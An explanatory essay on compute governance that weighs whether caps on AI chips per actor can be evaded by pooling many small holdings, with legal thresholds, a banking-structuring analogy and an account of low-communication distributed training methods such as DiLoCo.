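# Limits on AI chips per actor, and why many small actors make them hard to enforce

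## Why computing power is used to regulate AI

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" is short for computing power. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to build the most capable AI systems, and governments can find and count chips far more easily than ideas. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and the European Union and California impose legal duties on companies whose models took more than a set amount of computing to build. Some proposals go further and would limit the chips that any one person or organisation may hold, or require each holder to register them. The standard objection is that a group whose members each have a single processor at home could stay within such a limit and still build a powerful model together. Whether that objection succeeds depends partly on engineering and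 partly on what the rule counts.

### Training runs and how to measure them

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers (parameters, or weights) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The parameters start as random values, so the output is gibberish at first. During a training run, the developer's computers pass text through the network in small units called tokens, each a word or part of one, and compare the network's prediction of the next token with the actual one. They then adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error and repeat the process with the next batch, over trillions of tokens for a large model. Afterwards the developer usually refines the model with shorter rounds of training, such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples. Running the finished model is called inference, and producing one answer takes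 a tiny fraction of the computing used in training.

The arithmetic happens on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. Gaming PCs contain consumer GPUs. Data centres use more powerful GPUs built for AI, called AI chips. Most proposals use one model, Nvidia's H100, as the standard for measuring capacity. An "H100-equivalent" is a unit equal to the capacity of one H100.

FLOP and FLOP/s look almost identical but measure different things. FLOP (floating-point operations) is the total number of additions and multiplications used in a training run, while FLOP/s is the speed at which hardware performs them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. A few chips running for years can reach the same total as many chips running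 for a week.

For an ordinary language model a short formula gives the total in advance:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen on the forward pass through the network, and about four happen on the backward pass, when the computer works out how each parameter should change. In guidelines for AI developers, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

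Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can calculate the same quantity by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. In the Commission's example, a model took 370,000 hours of H100 time. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and half of that achieved, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30% either way.

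### What makes compute attractive to regulators

Compute is useful to regulators because it roughly tracks how well a model performs. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and compute. These patterns are known as scaling laws, and developers have responded to them by spending more on compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The amount of compute a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so most of the growth came from bigger budgets and more chips.

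The link between compute and capability makes a threshold hard to evade. A company can tune a model to score badly on a particular test without making it much less capable, but *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) points out that a developer who cuts compute to stay below a legal threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. The link is loose, however. Specific abilities can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. For such reasons, Heim wants a threshold to trigger closer scrutiny of a model, which would then determine whether the model is dangerous.

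Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for regulating compute rather than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. They name four properties of compute that the others mostly lack.

Computing power is detectable, at least in bulk. AI supercomputers can hold tens of thousands of chips and draw up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. They sit in buildings that can cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and power contracts. Some owners might hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant, though a project of that size is hard to keep secret. A satellite picture of a data centre does not show which models are being trained there.

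Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging it. Anyone who wants computing power must own or rent chips, and a chip busy with one customer's work is unavailable to others. Algorithms and published data are harder to restrict because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

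Computing power is also easier to measure than talent. Officials can count chips and look up each one's speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Nobody has a comparable measure of talent. Citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers and vary by field.

The last property is that some stages of the supply chain depend on very few firms. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relies on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch firm ASML. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A government that can regulate these firms can therefore control the supply of nearly every new AI chip before it reaches a customer.

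Not all four properties hold at small scale. A single GPU in a spare room draws no unusual power and needs no permit, so it is almost impossible to detect. Excludability depends on the owner, so it does not help when the owner is a willing participant. Chips can still be counted if somebody knows they exist. The supply chain is as narrow for one AI chip as for ten thousand, though US export rules have mostly not restricted consumer GPUs. Sastry and colleagues warn that training spread across many data centres, or on lower-quality hardware, could undermine detectability if it became practical. They also advise regulators to exclude small-scale computing from their rules.

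### Rules on models, clusters and owners

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a legal duty or ban applies. "Compute" can mean either the work or the equipment, so a threshold can apply to the total FLOP used to develop one model, the capacity of a cluster (chips linked to work on one task), or the chips one owner holds. People often confuse these in debate, but a successful argument against a rule on owners may not apply to a rule on models.

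The laws now in force concern models. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. By the formula above, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the company placing such a model on the European market must notify the Commission within two weeks. The company must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It may argue that its model is less capable than the training compute suggests, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties.

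The European Commission counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data toward a model's total, along with the main training run. If developers merge the weights of separately trained models, the total also includes the compute used to train those models. It does not depend on the number of computers, sites or owners, so dividing the work among them does not help developers stay under a threshold.

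EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed some parts of it but left the threshold unchanged. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still has 10^25, and the Commission can change the number as technology develops. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, shows the chapter on general-purpose models applying from August 2025 and enforcement starting on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

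California's threshold is ten times higher. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public archive of AI laws, every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it on release and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These duties are the same whether a company owns its chips or rents them.

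*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law still in its early days. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and the state is working out how its agencies will check the claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws of the same type (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

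The main American rule on computing clusters is no longer in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, is better known for its rule on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it also required companies to report the location and total capacity of any large computing cluster they acquired, built or possessed. The requirement covered clusters in a single data centre with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. At the Commission's figure for peak speed, that capacity requires roughly 100,000 H100s, or about half as many using the chip's faster, less precise arithmetic. A cluster of this size could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in just over three weeks.

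The order required companies to report large clusters but did not limit their size. Its definition covered only clusters at a single site, so chips split between two buildings could fall outside it, even though Sastry and colleagues would count them as one cluster if they worked as one system. President Trump revoked the order, including the reporting requirement, when he took office in January 2025. Some later proposals would require registration at a much lower threshold, 16 H100s.

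Caps on chip ownership exist only as proposals. The enacted laws described above put their duties on the developers of large models, so owning many GPUs does not by itself break any of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, propose making it illegal for an individual to own more than, say, eight unmonitored H100s. The proposal appears in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They offer eight as an example and do not derive it from any calculation of what eight chips can do.

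They set the limit low because a limit that is too strict hampers a few people with interesting projects, while one that is too loose, in their view, ends in extinction. They therefore think nobody should spend time working out exactly how large a data centre can safely be. The argument is sound if the danger is as great as they believe, but a reader who thinks extinction very unlikely has little reason to prefer a limit of eight chips to one of eight hundred. The proposal is also less sweeping than it may sound to the owner of a gaming PC. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000 by their estimate, and the word "unmonitored" suggests that larger holdings could continue under supervision. They do not expect hardware limits to work forever. Researchers might find algorithms that need far less computing power, so the two also want to ban that research.

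The three kinds of rule can be compared using the hardware arithmetic. The times below assume that each H100 sustains half its peak speed, no matter how many are used together.

| Chips working together | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Time to 10^26 FLOP (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s, one owner at the proposed cap | 10 months | 80 years | 800 years |
| 8,000 H100s, a thousand such owners | 7 hours | 1 month | 10 months |
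| 100,000 H100s, about the size in the 2023 order | 34 minutes | 2 days | 23 days |

The Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP, the lowest of the three thresholds. One owner at the cap could reach that total within a year but could not reach the two higher ones. A thousand such owners could pass California's threshold in ten months, if chips in a thousand homes could train one model as efficiently as chips in a data centre. Their model would exceed the legal threshold no matter who supplied the hardware, but to enforce the law, an authority would have to learn of the model and find someone to hold responsible. No owner would have exceeded the ownership cap, and no single site would have held a cluster large enough to report.

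## The objection, premise by premise

Critics of chip limits build their case on groups such as a thousand owners with eight H100s each. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The rule counts what each actor holds.
2. A group can divide a large training run among members who each stay within the limit.
3. The divided run still yields the kind of model that the rule was meant to stop.
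4. Someone can bring enough members together.
5. The authority cannot tell that they are acting together.

So, the critics conclude, the rule fails.

Whether a rule counts each actor's holdings depends on its wording. The cap proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares does, while the EU and California thresholds count a model's total compute. A rule about hardware can also cover pooling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted an international agreement that would require registration of any group of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents, including chips in different places if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The draft would therefore prohibit pooling to get round the limit. MIRI acknowledged this in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), but added that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable".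 Careful drafting can make the first premise false, and the argument then depends much more on what the authority can find out.

A divided training run may not produce a good model, because chips that share a run have to keep exchanging results, and over slow connections some of the work is wasted. A group might perform 10^26 operations and end up with a model that a data centre could have trained with far fewer. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated such runs and tracked the amount of computing separately from the quality of the resulting model.

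The last two premises are hard to satisfy together, because recruiting a crowd of strangers takes publicity, which alerts the authority. The blogger Scott Alexander relies on this point in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), his defence of Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China to regulate AI. By Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander thinks the Chinese government might just manage to enlist that many, but not in secret.

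### How many owners a large run would need

A single H100 is far too slow to train a large model. Suppose it performs 10^15 useful operations per second, about half its peak in the faster, less precise arithmetic. It would then need 10^10 seconds, or 317 years, to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times California's threshold, would take nearly 16,000 years.

A hundred thousand owners with one H100 each could finish the larger run in 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about two months, if pooling cost nothing. At the $25,000 per chip that Rahman assumes, they would have spent $2.5 billion between them. The general formula is:

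owners needed = C / (k × s × T)

C is again the training compute, k the number of chips each owner holds, s the useful speed of one chip and T the length of the run in seconds. If pooling wastes half the work, the run needs twice as many owners. Lowering the limit from sixteen chips to one multiplies the number of owners needed by sixteen, but no limit above zero makes the run impossible in theory.

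The number also depends on how long the group is willing to wait. While chips and algorithms are improving quickly, a very long run makes little sense, because a rival who starts later with better equipment will finish first. Rahman uses a formula from the research group Epoch AI for the longest run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the continuously compounded yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI. At recent rates, the result is about four and a half months. MIRI's agreement would slow all three. If it slowed them as much as Rahman assumes, the result would rise to 740 days. The table applies these times to a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, again assuming no losses from pooling.

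| H100s per owner | Owners needed, two-month run | Owners needed, 4.5-month run | Owners needed, 740-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 42,000 | 7,800 |
| 8 | 12,500 | 5,300 | 980 |
| 16 | 6,250 | 2,600 | 490 |

A strict international pause would therefore help evaders in one respect, since they could take their time without falling behind. But a longer run would also give investigators two years to find them instead of two months. Rahman expects some evaders would still choose long runs, because a faster run needs more chips, money and sites at once.

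### Thresholds as instructions for evaders

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made an influential version of the objection in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in autumn 2024 after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill, SB 1047. Ball was writing about know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which would require data centres to identify their customers. Checking every customer would be very burdensome, so SB 1047 limited the duty to customers renting enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Ball argued that such a limit gives anyone who wants to avoid the check "precise instructions for how to do so". The customer can split the training run into pieces, perhaps three or four, perhaps millions, and stay below the limit at every facility.

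Ball thought AI training was unlikely ever to resemble Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their home computers to simulate proteins. He did not know whether a training run could span data centres with different owners or mix different kinds of chip, though experiments cited by Rahman have since shown that mixing chips can work. But he was persuaded because nearly everyone in AI would gain from better methods of training across several sites. Large companies could get round local shortages of electricity, universities could combine their few hundred GPUs each, and Chinese developers could make better use of the chips they have under American export controls.

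The point about incentives has held up well, but the point about instructions supports the objection less than it seems to. An evader can use a published limit to work out how much to hide at each facility, but success depends on what the facilities record and whether anyone compares the records.

Ball also warned that attempts to control AI could resemble the War on Drugs, with governments driving development out of sight and ending up with less control than before. This risk probably depends on how severe the rule is. Ball was not much worried that OpenAI or another leading company would hide its training runs. Such a company would have little reason to hide them if it only had to report them, but much more reason if they were banned. Rahman likewise finds that the extra cost of dispersed training makes it unattractive today, but that developers might pay it if regulation blocked the usual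 way of training.

In an early exchange on an online forum, one participant asked how anybody could easily get round a limit strict enough to constrain OpenAI or Google. Another replied that people could combine many accounts under false identities, and that open-source developers were close enough behind the leaders to try. The first objected that such runs would still be enormous, and so expensive that only the richest organisations could attempt them. The reply was that enthusiasts could crowdfund them, as cryptocurrency projects had done.

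Crowdfunding might well raise the money, but a project that collects $2.5 billion and buys 100,000 chips is one large owner with many donors, so an ownership cap still applies to it. The objection works only if the donors buy and keep their own chips.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, goes further than Ball. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports his view that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control over the world's networked computers. He considers such control unrealistic at best. He would be right if ordinary computers could do the work of AI chips. As long as they mostly cannot, a regulator can focus on AI chips, which are a much smaller class of hardware.

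### How banking law deals with splitting

Banks in the United States have faced the same problem for decades. They must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and that threshold is public. A bulletin from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, describes a man who handed a teller two stacks of $10,000 for two accounts. When the teller began to fill in the report, the man took $100 from each stack and deposited $9,900 in each account. A court convicted him of structuring, which means arranging transactions to avoid a report.

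Congress made splitting cash in this way a crime in 1986. Several federal appeals courts had held that it was not one, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Many pending cases collapsed, and later that year Congress removed the requirement. Since then prosecutors have needed to show only that the defendant acted to evade the report.

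FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from the council of federal bank regulators, quotes the legal definition as covering a person "acting alone, or in conjunction with, or on behalf of, other persons". The definition applies to any amount of cash, at any number of banks, over any number of days. The person's purpose separates the crime from ordinary business. A customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday may have done nothing wrong, and under the guidance, banks should look into the account's history before drawing a conclusion.

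Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call the same tactic "compute structuring" when it is applied to computing work. The parallel shows that if a legislature's first rule leaves a loophole by counting each transaction separately, the legislature can forbid the splitting itself and treat people who act together as one.

The analogy is closest for cloud computing, because a cloud provider, like a bank, handles every transaction and keeps records of its customers. Nobody does this for a GPU that runs at its owner's home. The test of purpose could also miss volunteers who train a model in public because they want a free model, since they are not trying to evade a report. To cover them, a law against pooling would have to forbid the joint run itself, whatever the motive.

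Splitting a training run is harder in one respect than splitting cash into small deposits. A $9,900 deposit keeps its full value without further contact with the other deposits, but chips working on one model at the same time must keep communicating, which costs money and leaves traces. Late discovery is worse with a model, however, because a court can often seize laundered money, whereas the group that trained the model may already have copied it and passed it on.

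### Four cases that the objection runs together

Most people who hear of training over the internet imagine individuals or small data centres pooling spare computers, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* observes. The objection is also applied to companies with many sites, customers with many accounts and people who need no partners. Its five premises hold better in some of these cases than in others.

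**Volunteers who pool openly.** *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses the term "decentralised training" for runs in which many contributors supply the chips and no central body coordinates them. Each contributor may be within an ownership cap. The authority can easily learn of the project from its open invitation to volunteers, but stopping the run is harder. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the computers coordinate directly with one another and carry on if some of them disappear, so closing down one contributor achieves very little. No training network had become fully decentralised when the paper was written. If a project depends on a company or a central server, the authority can order the company or the server's operator to stop.

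**One organisation with many small sites.** Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training. A cap on ownership already forbids it, because all the chips have the same owner however many buildings they are in. The organisation is trying to escape rules on clusters. Rahman simulates a well-funded developer of this kind and finds that it could exceed every existing or proposed threshold for training compute with sites too small to need registration. It would have to buy a great deal of hardware without attracting attention and employ people to install and maintain it at possibly hundreds of locations, and any of those workers could report the operation.

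The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz were less worried when they spoke to the news site Transformer for *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only around a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several locations, so a government would have few buyers to watch. The article also argued that the sites would be too large to hide, or would need conspicuous new fibre-optic cables between them. Rahman's results weaken that argument because his simulated sites are small and use ordinary broadband, but the chip purchases would still be large enough for a government to trace.

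**One customer with many cloud accounts.** The customer owns no chips, so an ownership cap does not affect it. It can divide the work among accounts that run at the same time, or use them one after another and pass the partly trained model along. Seferis and Fist regard the sequential method as the simplest and cheapest, since each stage is a normal training job in an ordinary data centre and the accounts never have to communicate during the run. The difficulties of training over the internet therefore do not prevent it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that providers estimate how much compute each customer uses, and these records could expose a customer who spreads one run over several accounts or companies.

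**Many people each do harm alone.** In this case, each person downloads a finished model, or trains a small one, and misuses it on a single GPU. Nobody needs to pool anything, so the premises about dividing runs, gathering members and hiding cooperation don't apply, and even a perfect system for detecting pooled training wouldn't help. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. He also considers a future in which one consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and concludes that regulation through compute would then probably become infeasible. This is a serious problem for chip limits, but evidence that volunteers can train a model together does not show that it has arrived.

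### Whether a rule must be impossible to evade

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that some group could evade the rule. To conclude that the rule fails, the critic needs a sixth premise, usually unstated, that a rule is worthless if somebody can evade it with enough money or effort. Few laws would pass that test. Structuring is still one of the suspected crimes that American banks report most often, according to FFIEC, yet the United States has kept its reporting rule.

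Supporters of chip limits mostly judge them by the costs, delays and risks they impose on evaders. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a proposal on an online forum, concedes that technical protections cannot hold out forever against an extremely capable adversary, but aims to make it harder for one to collect hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Rahman likewise says that his proposed limit on a cluster's memory would make evasion more expensive and require more sites, with more chances for somebody to reveal it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) defends using a threshold only as a first filter, and such a threshold is worth having if most developers do not try to escape it.

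Seferis and Fist are the most explicit about delay. They consider it infeasible to stop a malicious developer from ever training a frontier model. They assume the developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and they count a detection system as "effectively safe" if it stretches the work to three years or more. By then, they argue, the leading models will have advanced and the authorities will have had time to react. The first half of this argument depends on the rest of the industry continuing to advance. Under the pause that MIRI wants, a model that took three years to finish might still be among the most capable in the world. The delay also wouldn't make the model less dangerous if the danger lies in what it can do rather than in how it compares with other models.

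Barnett gives the best reason to accept something close to the sixth premise. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, he argues, other governments may have no way to verify that its owner has deleted every copy. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one hard drive. Authorities would then have to monitor both the groups of chips that can train such a model and the much smaller groups that can run it. On this view, a single evasion could undo years of enforcement.

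Suppose twenty groups attempt a secret run and each has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the rule reduces the number of groups to five, by raising costs and making them fear informants, the chance falls to 23%. The numbers are invented and the attempts might not be independent, but the rule in this example clearly does some good. Someone who thinks one success would mean extinction could still reasonably call 23% intolerable, which would make the rule too weak rather than worthless.

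Barnett himself wants stricter enforcement. If training across small clusters becomes practical, he suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, and lowering the permitted cluster size if that is not enough. He accepts that smaller permitted clusters would make tracking harder and more intrusive. He also mentions having internet providers look for suspicious traffic and intelligence agencies search for hidden operations, though a competent evader might disguise the traffic.

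## Whether separate GPUs can train one model

The objection's second and third premises, both about engineering, are that a group can divide a large training run among its members and that the divided run still yields a powerful model. Slow internet connections used to be the main reason to doubt both. Since 2023, researchers have cut the communication needed between GPUs so much that memory is now the bigger obstacle for someone with a single GPU, which cannot hold a large model.

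### Why ordinary training fails at home speeds

Developers usually spread training over many chips by data parallelism. Each node (a site or machine taking part in the run) holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the training text. It then computes a gradient from its share, which is a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change that parameter to reduce the error. The nodes average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical.

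The gradient contains one number for each of the model's parameters, and the nodes exchange it at every training step. Fast cables make this practical inside a data centre. Internet connections carry roughly 100 to 1,000 times less data per second, according to *Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay by Pluralis, a company that develops training over the internet.

Epoch AI calculated what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). If each number in the gradient takes up 32 bits and every node has to send and receive the whole list, one exchange takes

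2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days

At 63 million tokens per step, the run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so communication alone would take about 5,000 years. At this speed, only a model with at most about 600 million parameters could be exchanged in ten minutes.

### DiLoCo

The nodes do not have to agree after every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, let them work alone for long stretches and compare results only occasionally. The name stands for "distributed low-communication" training, and the method works like this:

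1. Every node starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each node trains its copy alone for H steps, typically several hundred, on its own share of the data.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, which shows how far its copy has moved and in what direction.
4. The nodes average these differences.
5. A second optimiser uses the average to update the shared model. It has momentum, meaning that it carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.
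6. Every node receives the updated model, and the next round begins.

With M nodes, the average in step 4 is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

where θ_old stands for the shared parameters at the start of the round and θ_m for node m's parameters at the end. Each exchange is as large as before, but there are H times fewer of them.

In the main experiment, eight nodes trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged updates every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means the model predicts text better), slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary data parallelism, which used the same amount of computing and 500 times as much communication. A single node that made eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

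*OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) reproduced the method with nodes in three countries on two continents. The chips spent 90–95% of the time computing rather than waiting for data.

Cutting communication 500-fold would reduce Epoch AI's 5,000 years to about ten, which is still far too long. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated the connection speeds that large models would need. For a 671-billion-parameter model with an exchange every 300 steps, each site would need 1.7 gigabits per second (Gbps) to keep its chips busy half the time, compared with 324 Gbps for ordinary data parallelism. Even 1.7 Gbps is 28 times the home upload speed.

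### Smaller updates, sent in the background

Compression reduces the size of each exchange. Quantisation rounds each number to fit in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both lose information, and a small change that the node rounds away in every exchange would never reach the shared model.

Error feedback fixes this by having each node save what it left out and add it to the next update. Suppose a parameter should move by 0.3 in every round, but a node can send only whole numbers and rounds down. The node sends 0 for three rounds while the unsent remainder grows to 0.9. In the fourth round the total reaches 1.2, so the node sends 1 and keeps 0.2. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) describes a method called SparseLoCo that combines error feedback with quantisation and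 sparsification.

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) compressed DiLoCo's updates to four bits. They also had the nodes exchange a few layers of the model at a time instead of all at once, which lowers the peak load on the connection, and keep training while the data is being sent.

Streaming DiLoCo sent 400 times fewer bits than data parallelism when training a one-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens, and reached about the same final quality. Over a 1 Gbps connection, the run would take an estimated 109 hours with data parallelism and less than one hour with Streaming DiLoCo. The experiment used only two copies of the model, so it provides little evidence about training with many participants.

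In Epoch AI's example, four-bit updates would shorten each exchange from eight days to one. With 500 steps between exchanges, the run would need about 470 exchanges, or roughly 16 months of communication, and the nodes could do much of their computing during that time. Training over home internet would then be slow but no longer hopeless, if each home could somehow hold a model of that size.

Updates can only be compressed so far. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that four-bit updates raised a model's prediction error by only 0.09%, but two-bit updates raised it by 32% and one-bit updates by 83%. Other researchers have tried one-bit updates, but Epoch AI notes that nobody has yet shown them to work at scale.

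### Training without waiting for the slowest node

In DiLoCo and its streaming version, all the nodes still have to synchronize with each other, so one slow or broken machine can delay the rest. This would be a serious problem for volunteers, whose computers differ in speed and may switch off without warning. Decoupled DiLoCo removes the need to wait. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace and sends updates to a central server, which combines those that have arrived and sends out the result. The server gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that drops out can later copy the current state from another learner and rejoin.

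The researchers tested this by simulating failures among 1.2 million chips, each of which broke down about once a year. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for data parallelism that could also drop broken chips and continue. Mixing chips from two generations did not hurt the model. In a separate test, eight learners spread across the United States trained a 12-billion-parameter model about as fast as learners in a single data centre.

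*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, says the connections in that test ran at 2–5 Gbps and that conventional training was more than 20 times slower. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large conventional run would arrange for more bandwidth in advance.

These connections ran between data centres and were at least 33 times faster than a home upload connection. The test is therefore good evidence that one organisation can train a model across several sites, but much weaker evidence that volunteers can do so from home.

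The same paper's simulations are more encouraging for small models on slow connections. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained across eight sites with four-bit updates and five seconds of computing per step, would need about 50 Mbps per site to keep the chips busy half the time, which a home connection can provide. Adding sites barely changes this requirement because the traffic per site is proportional to 2(n − 1)/n, where n is the number of sites. That factor is 1.75 for eight sites and never exceeds 2.

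### The penalty for many participants

A different problem arises in a large crowd, where separately trained copies of the model drift apart and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Charles and colleagues measured this effect with up to eight copies, or replicas, exchanging updates every 30 steps. The table shows the change in prediction error compared with ordinary data parallelism on the same number of tokens.

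| Model size (parameters) | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and mostly shrinks as models get larger. With two replicas, the larger models did slightly better than under data parallelism.

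These small percentages matter because prediction error falls so slowly with scale that even a 1% improvement takes a lot of computing. Epoch AI converted the results into computing power and found that a run on eight nodes needs about 1.5 times as much compute as a run on one node to reach the same quality. If the penalty keeps growing by the same factor each time the number of nodes increases eightfold, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a data centre. Epoch AI calls this estimate naive.

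The extrapolation goes very far beyond the data, since 10,000 is 1,250 times the largest number of replicas in the experiments. Small changes in the method also give different answers. Charles and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters and M the number of replicas. In these experiments the amount of training text grew in proportion to the model, so compute grew with N². Keeping L constant as M rises therefore requires compute to grow by a factor of M^(2 × 0.0116/0.0985), or about M^0.24. Eight replicas need 1.6 times as much compute as one, and 10,000 need nearly nine times as much. Another formula in the paper predicted the results for a larger model more accurately, but it gives absurd answers for thousands of replicas. The data are not enough to show whether 10,000 replicas would really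 need three times as much compute, nine times or much more.

Few results exist for more than eight replicas, and they are mixed. One difficulty is that the replicas' updates point in nearly unrelated directions, so they partly cancel when averaged. The average of M such updates is about 1/√M as long as each one, or about a third as long for eight replicas and a hundredth as long for 10,000. Decoupled DiLoCo got better results by averaging the lengths and directions separately. Even so, its model with 2 billion parameters did slightly worse with 16 replicas than with eight, though the paper predicts that larger models and longer training will reduce the gap.

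The original DiLoCo experiments used up to 64 replicas, each doing a fixed amount of work. Going from eight replicas to 64 therefore took eight times as much computing, but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. This may be partly because the model was small and might not have gained much from extra computing in a data centre either. The result still suggests that each new volunteer would add less than a full share of useful work.

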